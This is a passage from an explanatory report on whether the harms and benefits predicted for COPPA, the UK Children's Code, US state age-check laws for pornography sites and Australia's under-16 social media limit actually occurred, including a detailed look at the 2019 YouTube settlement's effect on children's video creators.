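# Did the predicted harms of earlier online child-safety laws occur?

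## The four laws and the kinds of harm that were predicted

Online child-safety laws limit what websites and apps may do with users below a certain age. Some restrict the data that a service may collect from a child, others regulate how a service designs its product, and the strictest keep children out altogether. The best-known early example is the US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA), which covers children under 13. In December 2025, Australia became the first country to bar everyone under 16 from social media, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026).

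Four laws now have enough of a record to check predictions against, though Australia's has only a year: COPPA, the UK's Age Appropriate Design Code, the age checks that many US states impose on pornography sites, and Australia's minimum age. Opponents predicted that companies would shut down services, that children would lie about their age, and that adults would have to give websites identity documents. Supporters predicted more privacy, more safety and, in Australia, better mental health. People still make such predictions about newer laws. When Australia's parliament passed a separate Digital Duty of Care Act in November 2026, covering games, apps and AI chatbots, the US ambassador warned that its fines would push platforms to "censor lawful speech", as McGuirk (2026) reported in *Australia passes online safety law*.

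### What each law requires

COPPA applies to commercial websites and apps that target children under 13, and to general-audience services that actually know they are collecting personal information from a child under 13. Before collecting it, an operator must notify the parents and obtain "verifiable parental consent". Congress passed the law after the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, surveyed 212 commercial children's sites in March 1998 and found that 89 percent collected personal information from children and one percent required a parent's consent. COPPA became law on 21 October 1998, and the FTC's rule implementing it took effect on 21 April 2000. The FTC amended the rule in 2013 and again in 2025, and the latest version has been in full effect since 22 April 2026 (Dupree and Bates 2026, *COPPA's Amended Rule Is Now in Full Effect*).

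COPPA leaves a large gap. According to FTC staff guidance for parents, an operator does not have to ask visitors their age, and one that does ask, in a neutral way, may rely on the answer even if the child lied. COPPA also applies to the people who make children's videos, as well as the company that hosts them. In 2019 YouTube agreed to pay $170 million to settle allegations that it had illegally collected children's data, and Collins pointed out in *FTC Reaches Landmark Settlement Regarding Kids' Privacy* that the FTC now regards each commercial channel as an operator.

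The UK's Age Appropriate Design Code, or Children's Code, covers online services that under-18s are likely to use, even if they are not aimed at children. These include apps, social media, messaging, games and connected toys (Hunton, 2020). Section 123 of the Data Protection Act 2018 required the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data regulator, to write the code (Antoniou, 2020, *ICO's Age Appropriate Design Code comes into effect*). It contains 15 standards for design and data handling, and requires services to give children a baseline of data protection automatically. The code came into force on 2 September 2020 with a one-year transition, so companies have had to meet it in full since September 2021. The ICO cannot enforce the standards directly, but takes them into account when it enforces the Data Protection Act (Taylor Wessing, 2020). A company that changed its settings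 in 2021 may therefore have had several legal reasons for doing so.

Some US states require pornography sites to check that every visitor is at least 18. Sites that rely on a tick box instead of a government identity document or a comparable method face fines. Louisiana's law came first, on 1 January 2023, and 25 states, including Louisiana, had such laws by June 2026 (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026, *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*). The US Supreme Court upheld the Texas law in June 2025, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*. Pornhub, the largest site, blocks visitors of every age in most of these states, while its two biggest competitors carried on without any checks.

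Since 10 December 2025, Australia's law has required social media platforms to take "reasonable steps" to prevent under-16s from having accounts, according to eSafety (2025), the country's online safety regulator. Parliament had passed the law a year earlier. It applies to ten platforms: Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Snapchat, TikTok, X, YouTube, Reddit, Kick and Twitch. It does not cover messaging apps, online games, or services for education or health support. A platform that fails to take reasonable steps can be fined up to A$49.5 million (about US$34.5 million), but children and parents face no penalty (Australian Department of Infrastructure, *Social media minimum age*).

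The Australian limit is still in force in December 2026, but the High Court, the country's highest, may strike it down. Reddit and a Sydney group, the Digital Freedom Project, argue that it infringes the constitution's implied freedom of political communication. The court heard the case on 3 and 4 November and will probably take months to rule, the Associated Press reported in *Australia argues in court that social media ban is needed* (2026). The government concedes that the limit has worked less well than it hoped. It wants higher fines and stronger investigative powers for eSafety, and in August a Senate committee backed a bill to provide them, So (2026) reported in *Senate committee backs bill boosting eSafety commissioner authority*. A formal review has to begin before December 2027.

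### What opponents and supporters predicted

The harms that critics forecast for these laws fall into six kinds:

- Cost and exit: obeying the law costs so much, or cuts revenue so far, that a company or creator withdraws a service or produces less. Collins expected children's videos to become less lucrative after the YouTube settlement.
- Evasion: users get round the restriction and stay on the same service. A 12-year-old types in a false birth date, or a Texan turns on a VPN, software that makes a user appear to be connecting from another place.
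- Displacement: users move to another service, perhaps a worse one. Someone whom Pornhub turns away goes to a site that never checks ages.
- Loss of privacy: age assurance, meaning any method of establishing a user's age, from a typed birth date to face estimation to an identity document, creates records that can leak. A hacker steals a folder of scanned driving licences.
- Over-blocking: lawful users, usually adults, lose access because of a rule meant for children. A 40-year-old in a state where Pornhub has blocked everyone is one of them.
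- Isolation: children lose contact with friends or with sources of help. A teenager in a small town can no longer reach the support group that met on Instagram.

These predictions conflict more than critics tend to admit. Predicting that children will evade the law partly means predicting that it will have no effect, since a child who stays on Instagram under a false birth date has lost no friends there. Predicting isolation, however, assumes that the law will work. Both can come true for different children, but a critic who expects nearly every child to evade the age limit cannot also expect it to isolate nearly every child.

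Some objections fit none of the six kinds of harm. *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the mother of a former plaintiff in the Australian case told reporters the ban would leave young people ignorant of safe online behaviour. Nobody will be able to check that prediction for some years, because it concerns what today's 14-year-olds will know at 18.

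Supporters of COPPA and the UK code promised changes in how services behave. Parents would control what companies learned about their young children, and under-18s in the UK would get data protection without asking for it. The FTC says in its guidance that COPPA will not keep children away from pornography or other unsuitable material, so their continued exposure to it should not count as a failure of that law. The promises behind the state laws and the Australian limit were bigger. State legislators wanted minors to stop seeing pornography, and Australian government lawyers told the High Court that social media design exposes children to seven risks: addictive use, poor sleep, depression, anxiety, suicidal thoughts, worse disordered eating and stronger ADHD symptoms. This implies that keeping children off the platforms should reduce all seven.

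That last forecast depends on children leaving the platforms and on the platforms being a cause of the trouble. eSafety described the law's background as growing evidence of an "association" between social media use and harm to children's health and wellbeing, but an association would also appear if unhappy teenagers spent more time on their phones. Both main parties supported the bill in 2024, but the Parliament of Australia's *Bills Digest No. 39, 2024-25* (2024) recorded that some researchers in relevant fields had urged the government to take a different approach.

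### How to judge a prediction

Judging whether a forecast came true requires a checkable claim, a date, evidence that services obeyed the law, and some estimate of what would have happened without it.

Many forecasts are too vague to test. Noah Jones, a Sydney teenager who was for a time a plaintiff against the Australian law, called it "a stepping stone" to censorship, and it is hard to name an observation that would prove him wrong. On the supporters' side, the ICO launched its code under the headline that it "will help protect children online", which Wired-Gov carried in *ICO's Children's Code will help protect children online* (2020). That claim leaves out which harms the code would reduce and by how much. "Creators will earn less from children's videos" is a far better prediction because researchers can measure earnings.

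A forecast counts only if it dates from before the law or soon after, while the outcome was still open. It also needs a time by which the effect should show. eSafety published survey results from three months after the Australian limit began and said it was too early to assess whether the policy had achieved its intended outcomes. It would have been premature at that point for an opponent to declare the law a failure on mental health or for a minister to declare it a success.

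Compliance, meaning what services do to obey a law, is easy to confuse with what users do. Meta said in December 2026 that it had removed 1,536,000 Australian accounts belonging to under-16s from Facebook and Instagram. That figure is evidence about Meta's efforts, but it does not measure how many children came back under a new birth date. Conversely, eSafety cautioned that its survey of children's use did not settle whether platforms had complied, because the legal test concerns the steps a platform took.

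Compliance matters most for a conditional forecast, one that applies only if something else happens first. Suppose a critic wrote that strict enforcement would drive small forums out of the country, but the regulator never took action against a small forum and every forum stayed open. That outcome would disprove a flat prediction that the law would drive small forums out, but not the critic's prediction about strict enforcement.

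The last ingredient is the counterfactual, or what would have happened without the law. Researchers can't observe it, so they have to estimate it, and much of the disagreement about these laws is over how well they have done so.

With those pieces in place, a prediction can receive one of four verdicts:

- It occurred. The effect appeared at roughly the forecast size, or at a clearly noticeable size if the forecaster gave none, and a credible comparison ties it to the law.
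- It occurred in part. The effect was real but smaller or briefer than the forecast, or it touched only some of the people or services that the forecaster had in mind.
- It did not occur. Services obeyed the law, someone looked with a method able to detect the effect, and the effect was absent or ran the other way.
- It could not be tested. The claim was too vague, its date or condition has not arrived, or no adequate data exist.

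Partisans most often blur the line between the last two. A survey of 100 teenagers that finds no rise in loneliness shows very little, because a sample that small could reliably detect only a large rise. The same rule applies to benefits. Brown and colleagues could follow adults' visits to pornography sites in detail, but comparable data were unavailable for minors, whom the state laws exist to protect.

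### Estimating the counterfactual

The most useful tool here is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change over the same period in an unaffected one. In a hypothetical example, State A starts checking ages on adult sites in July and State B does not. Researchers record the average weekly minutes that residents of each state spend on such sites.

| | Before July | After July | Change |
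|---|---|---|---|
| State A (new law) | 50 | 38 | −12 |
| State B (no law) | 40 | 36 | −4 |

A newspaper looking only at State A would report a fall of 12 minutes. But use fell by 4 minutes in State B as well, perhaps because people spend less time indoors in summer. If State A would have followed the same course, its counterfactual is 50 − 4 = 46 minutes, and the law's effect is the distance from there to the 38 that researchers actually recorded:

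(38 − 50) − (36 − 40) = −12 − (−4) = −8 minutes.

The calculation assumes that use in the two states would have changed by the same amount without the law, which economists call parallel trends. State A's higher starting level does not matter. But if use had already been dropping by 12 minutes every six months in State A and by 4 in State B, the calculation would still produce −8 even if the law had done nothing. Researchers therefore check whether the two groups moved together in the months or years before the law, though they cannot prove that this would have continued.

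The American state laws suit this method especially well because they began at different times. Brown and colleagues used a "stacked" version, which treats each state's starting date as a separate small experiment and then pools the results. COPPA and the Australian limit each began nationwide on one day, so there was no neighbouring state without the law to compare.

In Australia the main evidence so far comes from a repeated survey of the same people. eSafety and its academic partner, Stanford University's Social Media Lab, are following more than 4,000 children and families for two years. Because children tend to use social media more as they get older, comparing their use before and after the law can understate its effect. Suppose 60 percent of a group of 12- and 13-year-olds use TikTok before the law takes effect and 57 percent use it a year later, a drop of 3 percentage points. Without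 the law, the figure might have risen to 66 percent as they aged, in which case the law would have reduced use by 9 points.

The 66 has to come from outside the survey, such as from children of the same age in an earlier year or in a country without a limit, and each of those comparisons raises its own doubts. Families also drop out over two years, and those who leave may differ from those who stay. Still, following individuals can show, as state averages cannot, whether the children who lost their accounts are the same ones who later report feeling cut off from their friends.

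## Official reviews and parent surveys: COPPA's first decade

COPPA is the oldest of the four laws, but the evidence on its first ten years is limited. It consists mostly of what companies and campaigners told the FTC, plus one official review and one survey of parents. This evidence is enough to judge the forecast that children would lie about their age, but not the forecast that small websites would close.

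### Forecasts before the rule took effect

In its proposed rule of April 1999, the FTC (1999) assumed that 300 children's websites would each need 60 hours to write and post a privacy policy and set up a way of notifying parents, or 18,000 hours in the first year. After that it expected 1,800 hours a year, enough for 30 new sites. It also certified that the rule would not have a significant economic impact on a substantial number of small firms, on the grounds that the Act itself, not the rule, imposed nearly all the costs. The certification therefore does not imply that the total costs would be small.

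Two members of Congress and the Small Business Administration asked for a fuller analysis, and the FTC published one in July. According to the FTC's *Initial regulatory flexibility analysis* (1999), the 60 hours covered only privacy notices. The FTC had no basis for estimating how long it would take to obtain parents' consent, show parents their children's records or secure the data, so it asked companies for figures.

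Companies did have figures for consent. The FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (1999), the final version that November, cites these estimates from comments and a workshop:

| Way of obtaining a parent's consent | Estimated cost per child |
|---|---|
| Form returned by post or fax | $0.89 to $2.81 |
| Automated telephone line | $0.97 |
| Credit card check | $2 to $3 |
| Digital credential from an identity-checking company | $3 to $4 |

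Companies could also lose users by requiring parental consent. Time Warner reported that online subscriptions to one of its magazines fell by 80 percent when it replaced online sign-up with a form that people had to download and mail in. Zeeks.com, a children's site, predicted high costs and a substantial fall in traffic to small sites.

The Center for Democracy & Technology, the American Civil Liberties Union and the American Library Association argued that requiring a parent's permission to enter a chat room would violate children's right to free speech. They raised the same concern about email accounts. The FTC replied that Congress had deliberately covered chat rooms because strangers could use them to reach children. But it softened the rule so that chat operators who deleted personal details before a message appeared did not count as collecting them, and companies that did not share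 children's data could obtain consent by email with a follow-up message. The forecasts of early 1999 therefore concerned a stricter draft than the rule that took effect, which is a reason to judge critics less harshly if their predictions proved too pessimistic.

The FTC intended the email concession to last only two years because it expected secure and affordable electronic consent to be available by then. VeriSign, which sold digital signatures, told the FTC that a year to 18 months would be enough for testing and adoption.

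Much of the worry about deception in 1999 concerned children posing as their parents. Disney told the workshop that 40 percent of its registered parents shared an email address with their children, so a child could easily approve her own request. The day before the rule took effect, Dan Pelson, chief executive of the teen website Bolt.com, told The Washington Times (2000) that the law would not stop children from simply lying about their age to get onto sites that now barred them.

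### What companies did in 2000

In February 2000, Pelson's own company, Bolt, had excluded everyone under 15, which removed about 50,000 of its 2.25 million users. eCrush, which passed on messages from secret admirers, decided to delete the accounts of 20,000 under-13s out of 350,000 customers. America Online deleted the profiles of anyone who gave an age under 13, according to Internet News' *First U.S. Online Privacy Law Goes Live*. Alloy.com, another site for teenagers, had promised not to email under-13s about products without their parents' permission. Its new policy, which NetFamilyNews printed beside the old one, prohibited under-13s from registering.

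A rough calculation shows why deletion was attractive. If every parent of eCrush's 20,000 children had agreed to a credit card check at $2 to $3, the checks would have cost $40,000 to $60,000. If four in five families had dropped out, as Time Warner's subscribers did, eCrush would have paid $8,000 to $12,000, plus the cost of building the system, to keep 4,000 children, about 1 percent of its customers. It would also have risked fines of up to $11,000 per violation. Deleting all the accounts lost it under 6 percent of its customers and avoided both the expense and the risk of fines.

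Children did lose messaging and social accounts, as critics had feared, but not everywhere. By 2006 new children's sites offered limited chat, and Club Penguin, an online game for children, was among the sites whose audiences had the highest share of children.

The cost forecasts are harder to check, because the companies' figures are statements to reporters. FreeZone, a portal for children aged 8 to 14, expected to spend about $100,000 on compliance. It already required parental consent, but Internet News reported that it still had to strengthen its privacy area and install larger links to it. The FTC had estimated that roughly this work would take 60 hours. At that estimate, FreeZone's figure comes to nearly $1,700 an hour, so either FreeZone exaggerated or counted other work, or 60 hours was far too low for a site of its size. FTC staff nevertheless kept the 60 hours, and in a later notice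 the FTC called it a "longstanding estimate".

### The FTC's review of 2007

Congress had ordered the FTC to review the rule after five years and report on how companies handled children's data, whether children could still reach the information they wanted, and whether children's websites remained available. The FTC's 2007 report, *Implementing the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act*, was favourable on all three. The FTC concluded that COPPA had helped to protect young children, did not appear to have reduced the number of children's sites, and needed no changes.

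The FTC's evidence consisted of 116 public comments, its staff's experience, a falling number of complaints from parents, and a list by the ratings company Nielsen of the 20 sites whose audiences had the largest share of children aged 2 to 12 in October 2006. The commenters, who included Nickelodeon, Time Warner and Mattel, agreed that the benefits outweighed the costs, but the FTC acknowledged that they offered "no empirical proof" beyond their own experience. Companies that had stopped serving children in 2000 also had little reason to comment in 2005.

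The Nielsen list can't support the conclusion about the number of sites, because a top 20 always has 20 entries. The forecast had been about small sites, but most of the entries belonged to large brands such as Disney, Barbie, Lego and Cartoon Network, so the list would have looked much the same even if hundreds of small sites had closed.

One commenter, the lawyer Parry Aftab, noted that some smaller sites for children and teenagers had shut during the internet crash of 2000, and suggested that the rule might have contributed. The FTC put this in a footnote and observed that plenty of entertaining children's sites remained. COPPA took effect about six weeks after the Nasdaq stock index peaked, so a simple count of closures could not separate the effect of the rule from that of the crash. Separating them required comparing small children's sites with small sites for adults, which went through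 the same crash without the rule. The FTC did not make this comparison, so it could not test the forecast about small sites.

The lack of a comparison group also weakens the favorable findings. The FTC had told the Senate that over 6 million American children aged 12 and under were online in 1998, up from 3.5 million a year earlier. With an audience growing that fast, the number of children's sites should have grown too. We would therefore expect a healthy number in 2006 whether COPPA had done no damage or had kept a hundred more sites from opening.

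The review is more useful on the forecast about consent technology, because that forecast had a deadline. The email concession was due to expire in April 2002, but the expected technology had not arrived, so the FTC extended the concession to 2005 and in 2006 decided to keep it with no end date. The regulator and the technology companies had been wrong, and their mistake was partly why websites adopted a minimum age instead of seeking consent.

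The FTC had asked for evidence about children lying about their age and received five comments. Two said that some children did it, two said it was not a problem in practice, and one said that no practical technology could stop a determined child. None measured how often it happened. The FTC did have one piece of indirect evidence, a second Nielsen list of the 20 sites that children aged 2 to 12 visited most. The list included MySpace, a social network for teenagers and adults, although a visit does not prove that a child had an account.

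### How a consent rule became an age floor of 13

Social networks' minimum age of 13 came from a gap in the COPPA rule, which lets general-audience sites rely on the age a visitor gives. COPPA itself does not forbid a 12-year-old to use a social network or a network to admit one. A general-audience site can turn away anyone who admits to being under 13 and has no further obligation to a child who enters a false birth date. The site then collects the child's data as if she were a teenager, and her parents do not get the notice or the right to delete her data that COPPA would otherwise give them.

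Sites faced greater legal risk if they learned that a user was under 13 and carried on regardless. In September 2006 the blogging network Xanga agreed to pay $1 million, then the largest COPPA penalty, after the FTC alleged that it had created 1.7 million accounts for users who had given ages under 13. FTC staff also advised sites to discourage lying by letting visitors enter any birth date, not saying why they were asking, and setting a cookie so that a child couldn't go back and try again. These steps could stop a naive child, but not one whose friends had already told her what age to enter.

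Facebook followed the same pattern. Its terms barred under-13s, and its sign-up page rejected them. According to *Why Parents Help Their Children Lie to Facebook About Age* (boyd, Hargittai and colleagues, 2011), chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said in 2011 that the company imposed the limit only because of COPPA. He had a commercial interest in blaming the law, but his account is believable because so many unrelated services also chose 13 as the cutoff. Facebook's terms also barred under-13s outside the United States, where COPPA did not apply.

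### The 2011 survey of parents

To find out what parents knew, boyd and her colleagues surveyed 1,007 American parents and guardians of children aged 10 to 14 in July 2011. Each answered questions about one child. The share who said that the child had a Facebook account rose steeply with age:

| Child's age | Has a Facebook account |
|---|---|
| 10 | 19% |
| 11 | 32% |
| 12 | 55% |
| 13 | 69% |
| 14 | 78% |

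Among these parents, 84 percent of those whose child was on Facebook had known when the child signed up. Of those who knew that their child had joined before 13, 68 percent had helped to create the account. Ninety percent of the parents who helped an underage child said that Facebook had a minimum age, so ignorance of the limit explains little of this. Many parents did not regard age limits as binding. Of all parents, 78 percent could name a circumstance in which they would let their child join a service below its age limit, most often for school or to keep in touch with family. Yet 89 percent thought that Facebook should have a minimum age, and on average they suggested nearly 15.

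The sample came from a panel of people who volunteered for surveys in return for entry to a prize draw. The researchers weighted it to match the national population of such parents, but weighting can't remove every difference between volunteers and everyone else. Parents also can't report accounts they don't know about. As a check, boyd and colleagues cite a Pew survey from about the same time, in which 45 percent of 12-year-old internet users said they used a social network. The two surveys had different respondents and slightly different questions, but both produced figures near half, which is good enough for this purpose.

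Pelson's forecast therefore came true. Every one of those underage accounts required a false birth date, and without COPPA Facebook would probably not have asked for a date of 13 or over. He also said that anyone who wanted to lie about their age would find a way. Lying was common, but many children waited until they were 13, so the age limit had some effect. In the Pew survey, use jumped from 45 percent at 12 to 82 percent at 13, a much bigger rise than one year of age would normally produce. A European survey from 2010 found that under-13s were generally more likely to use social networks in countries where the leading network had no age limit. Those countries are the nearest thing to a comparison group in COPPA's first decade, though they differed in other ways too.

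False birth dates also stay in a company's records. A child who joins at 10 by claiming to be 13 will be listed as 18 when she is 15, so any later protection that depends on her stated age won't cover her. Australian regulators later faced the same problem.

The survey suggests that COPPA did not give parents the control its supporters had promised over what companies learned about their children. Parents decided whether their children joined Facebook, but when a child joined with a false birth date, the parents had no say over the child's data. When the researchers asked why Facebook had a minimum age, only two parents mentioned privacy.

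The promised privacy benefit occurred in part, on sites made for children much more than on the general sites where many children went. A study by the Center for Media Education, a group that had campaigned on children's privacy, found a significant fall in data collection a year after the law's enactment, according to Boyd and her colleagues. Operators told the FTC in 2005 that they had redesigned activities to need no personal information, or only an email address. These are before-and-after accounts from interested parties, but the law required this change, and few sites had asked for parents' consent in 1998.

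### The 2013 rule change

In January 2013 the FTC widened its definition of personal information to cover identifiers that track a device across sites and apps, which advertisers use to target ads. Running such ads in a children's app now required parental consent. App developers predicted that the change would drive some of them out of the children's market. The change did not affect the age floor. The FTC had refused to extend COPPA to older minors or to general-audience sites, a decision the Center for Democracy & Technology had welcomed, so Facebook could continue to ask for a birth date and accept the answer.

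Official figures don't show whether developers left. Before the change, FTC staff assumed that about 30 new sites a year would come under the rule. They later raised this to 280 new operators a year, using comments from the 2013 rulemaking, and raised it again in 2025 using a different data source. Both increases followed a change in sources. The estimates cover only new operators, so they would not include a developer who dropped a children's app in 2013.

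Consumer Reports (2024), the US consumer organisation, complained to the FTC of "apparently widespread noncompliance" with COPPA. Developers who ignore the rule have no reason to leave because of it, so even proof that few had left would not show that complying was cheap.

Critics later claimed that harm had occurred. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Comments on the Federal Trade Commission's Implementation of the Children's Online Privacy* attributes a loss of children's content to the 2013 definition and the YouTube settlement that applied it to video. Testing that claim requires a comparison with producers whose work the rule did not affect.

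## Comparisons of producers: children's videos and apps

In January 2020, YouTube stopped showing personalised ads on children's videos but kept showing them on other videos. Creators affected by the change could therefore be compared with unaffected creators on the same site over the same period. Google, which owns YouTube, had made a similar change to children's Android games a few months earlier. Researchers have used both changes to test the prediction that producers of children's content would cut back if they lost advertising money.

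### The settlement and the "COPPAcalypse"

The FTC and New York's attorney general accused YouTube of using cookies to target ads at viewers of children's channels without asking their parents. YouTube had told one advertising company that it had no users under 13. According to the FTC, YouTube had also told the toymaker Mattel that it was "today's leader in reaching children age 6-11 against top TV channels".

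The settlement of September 2019 required YouTube to let channel owners label their children's videos and to follow COPPA's consent rule. YouTube avoided the cost of seeking consent by no longer collecting the data that required it, as other sites had in 2000 by deleting children's accounts. From 1 January 2020, advertisers could choose children's videos by topic or channel, but not by YouTube's data about the viewer. YouTube also stopped personalising search results and recommendations for videos labelled "made for kids", and removed comments, alerts about new videos and the option to save a video to a playlist.

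The changes applied worldwide, to old and new videos and to both adults and children watching them. A creator who failed to label a children's video risked a penalty of up to $42,530, and YouTube ran software to find unlabelled ones. YouTube chose to run this software and to remove viewer features; the settlement required neither, as the Future of Privacy Forum, a US think tank, pointed out.

Creators and viewers called the change the "COPPAcalypse". The FTC was reviewing the COPPA rule that autumn and received more than 175,000 comments, according to AdExchanger's *The FTC Gets An Earful On COPPA From YouTube Content Creators*. One commenter feared that "all my favorite channels may disappear". Another expected creators to move to other platforms or take on more sponsorship.

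The most important forecasts were about money. *COPPAcalypse?* (Johnson, Lin and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2019 article reporting that some channels had switched off personalised ads as a trial and seen their ad revenue fall by 60 to 90 percent. Popular children's channels said they would make fewer videos, turn to older audiences or stop altogether. Noah Phillips, then an FTC commissioner, worried that children would "see less and lower quality content".

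The advocates who had brought the original complaint disagreed. Fairplay, then called the Campaign for a Commercial-Free Childhood, accepted that creators would earn less, and blamed Google for building their incomes on illegal ads. But its *What Changes at YouTube Mean For Kids* called worries about a lack of content "overblown", predicted that children's videos would "absolutely not disappear", and said that children needed better videos, not more of them. The group also urged Google to take less than its usual 45 percent of ad sales and to explain how it would spend the $100 million it had set aside for children's content.

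The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), another campaign group, thought the settlement too weak. On the day of the announcement, it predicted in *FTC YouTube Settlement Fails to Safeguard Children's Privacy* (2019) that the companies' business model would change little.

### Comparing 5,066 channels

Johnson, Tesary Lin, James Cooper and Liang Zhong started from a list of the 100,000 YouTube channels with the most subscribers. They kept 5,066 American channels that mostly made education, entertainment, or film and animation videos, categories that together account for about 80 percent of children's videos. They collected data on the 1.8 million videos these channels released between July 2018 and December 2020.

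Before the settlement, 697 of the channels had released only children's videos, 597 had released both children's and other videos, and 3,772 had released no children's videos. The last group is the comparison group. YouTube did not restrict these channels' videos, but the channels had the same seasonal changes, including the drop in new videos after every Christmas.

Creators learned from an announcement in September 2019 what would change in January, and some cut back early. In those four months, the decline at children's channels was already about a third as large as it later became. Johnson and colleagues measured the effect against the months before the announcement, because using the autumn as the baseline would have understated it.

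Leaving out the terms for mixed channels and for the autumn of 2019, their equation is:

ln(videos + 1) = channel effect + week effect + β × (children's channel, after 1 January 2020) + error

The channel effect accounts for lasting differences between channels, and the week effect accounts for whatever happened to all of them at once, so β measures the extra change at children's channels. The "+ 1" is needed because many channels release nothing in some weeks and zero has no logarithm.

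The estimate of β was −0.129. The first draft reported this as a 13 percent fall in output, the figure in Program on Economics & Privacy's *New Publication* (2023), but that understates the fall because β applies to the log of videos + 1. For a channel that would have released 2 videos a week, videos + 1 falls from 3 to 3 × e^−0.129, or 2.64. That leaves 1.64 videos, which is 18 percent fewer.

Early versions of *COPPAcalypse?* also reported falls of 22 percent in views and 29 percent in new subscribers, and Johnson and colleagues presented those figures at a conference in 2024. The correct conversion gives falls of 20 and 25 percent. The version published in *Management Science* reports falls of 18 percent in output and 20 percent in views.

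Small channels lost far more than large ones. The March 2024 manuscript gives these estimates for the smallest and largest quarters of channels by number of subscribers:

| Channels | New videos | Views | New subscribers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's only, smallest quarter | −24% | −36% | −46% |
| Children's only, largest quarter | −11% | +2% | +2% |
| Mixed, smallest quarter | −22% | −21% | −38% |
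| Mixed, largest quarter | −10% | +8% | 0% |

The largest children's channels released somewhat fewer videos, but the changes in their views and subscribers are statistically indistinguishable from zero. Since these channels attract most of the viewing, the total time that children spent watching probably fell by much less than the 20 percent average.

The pattern fits the loss of recommendations and alerts, which help viewers find obscure channels. Johnson and colleagues can't separate this effect from that of losing personalised ads, because YouTube removed both on the same day. COPPA's rule allows a service to personalise content without parental consent under some conditions, so part of the damage to small channels came from YouTube going further than the law required.

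### Cheaper videos

Creators can also save money by putting less into each video. Johnson and colleagues compared each video's transcript with those of the channel's earlier videos and counted the video as original if more than half of its transcript was new. Before the settlement, 67 percent of the videos on children's channels were original by this measure. In the published version of the paper, the share of original videos fell by 9 percent, the share with captions written by a person fell by 28 percent, and ratings, measured as likes per view, fell by 9 percent.

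Combining the first of these with the fall in output gives 0.82 × 0.91 = 0.75, so children's channels released about a quarter fewer original videos. This estimate is approximate because the originality test covered only videos with English transcripts and excluded the 5 percent of channels that uploaded most.

Captions are the clearest sign of cost-cutting, because a human transcript costs money and YouTube's automatic one is free. Originality is a more ambiguous sign, because YouTube had stopped people from saving children's videos to playlists, and a creator who joined ten old songs into one long video may have been giving parents a substitute for a playlist. The ratings result is the weakest of the three. Likes per view stayed roughly flat on children's channels and rose on the others, which might only mean that teenagers and adults had started clicking "like" more often.

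### Could something else explain the fall?

The comparison group may also have been affected. Advertisers who could no longer target viewers of children's videos may have moved their money to other channels, whose owners would then have made more videos. That would exaggerate the gap. To check, Johnson and colleagues compared children's channels only with themselves a year earlier. The coefficient barely changed, from −0.129 to −0.131.

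Also subtracting the year-on-year change at the other channels shrank the estimate to −0.091, a fall of about 13 percent for a channel that would otherwise have released two videos a week. A much wider sample of 73,354 channels, from all countries and categories, gave a slightly larger fall than the main sample. A fall of 13 to 20 percent seems a fair estimate.

The result for mixed channels is less certain. The main estimate was a 16 percent fall in their output, but these channels had been slowing down before the settlement, and the strictest check showed almost no effect. The finding that they moved away from children's videos was more robust, and 36 percent of them released none in 2020. Some may have relabelled borderline videos, since a cartoon for 12-year-olds differs little from one for 13-year-olds and only the second could carry personalised ads.

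The pandemic began in the third month of the new regime and affected the two groups differently, because school closures raised demand for children's videos in particular. Views of children's channels recovered a little around March 2020 and then fell back. Without this extra demand, the measured fall in views would probably have been larger.

The pandemic could have affected output in either direction, because lockdowns may have made filming harder for some kinds of channel than for others. The best evidence that the pandemic didn't cause the cutback is that children's channels reduced their output sharply in January, before the lockdowns. The year-on-year check is weaker evidence on this point, because it compares the first half of 2020 with a period that had no pandemic.

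### Did the COPPAcalypse happen?

The forecast that creators would make fewer and cheaper children's videos came true. Phillips's forecast, which was more modest than most and did not predict the size of the effect, also came true. Both the quantity and quality of children's videos fell relative to a credible comparison group, and they stayed lower until at least December 2020, when the data end.

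The forecast of mass closures came true only in part. Of the channels that had made only children's videos, 17.5 percent released nothing in 2020, compared with 5.1 percent of channels that had made no children's videos. These are raw percentages, and Johnson and colleagues did not check whether children's channels already closed more often before 2020. However, they drew their list of channels from June 2021, so it leaves out some of the channels that had shrunk most. Four of YouTube's ten most-viewed channels in 2020 were for children, so Fairplay was right that the genre would survive, but it was too quick to dismiss the loss to small creators.

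The revenue forecast is harder to judge because YouTube doesn't publish ad prices. One creator showed Johnson and colleagues figures in which prices fell by 73 percent, within the predicted range. If that drop was typical and views fell by 20 percent, ad revenue fell by about 78 percent. An 18 percent cut in output would be a mild response to such a loss.

Creators who expected their income to collapse may have been right, but some viewers were wrong to expect the videos to vanish as a result. Johnson and colleagues offer some reasons why the videos survived. Some creators also earned money from YouTube Kids, a separate app that had never carried personalised ads, and others had sponsors or sold merchandise.

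### What the channel figures leave out

Johnson and colleagues measured the losses from the settlement but did not try to value the privacy gained. Others have tested whether targeted advertising on children's videos stopped. Tracking Exposed (2022), a group that audited online platforms, found that YouTube marked the ads beside these videos as not based on the viewer's data. In 2023, the advertising research firm Adalytics reported that targeted ads were still running there.

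AdExchanger's *Adalytics Claps Back At Google With Evidence Of Behaviorally Targeted Ads* describes how its reporter watched children's channels on YouTube for about ten minutes and saw ads for the internet provider Optimum and the shopping platform Shopify. Four advertising buyers told the reporter that they had also seen targeted ads on such channels. Google called the Adalytics report "deeply flawed" and denied breaking the law or its own policies. Such ads are suspicious, but they don't prove that YouTube used viewers' data to place them.

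Still, EPIC's forecast that little would change was wrong about children's videos. Creators would hardly have cut back if their ads had not changed, so the promised privacy benefit occurred at least in part. But children continued to see ads, and advertisers could still reach them by choosing a children's channel.

Whether children were worse off depends on what they would have watched and what they did instead. Educational channels also cut output, which suggests that the lost videos weren't all junk. But if YouTube is bad for young children, less of it might be good for them. Johnson and colleagues found almost no evidence on whether it is bad for them, because researchers have mostly studied older users and other platforms. In an experiment they cite, adults who lost access to YouTube moved to other social apps. Children may also switch apps, or they may spend the time outside.

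### Educational channels and Android games

Tobias Kircher of the Technical University of Munich and Jens Foerderer studied the YouTube settlement separately, using 1,676 educational channels from several English-speaking countries. According to Johnson and colleagues' summary of the results, uploads fell by 9.6 percent and the share of videos made for children fell by 12.8 percentage points.

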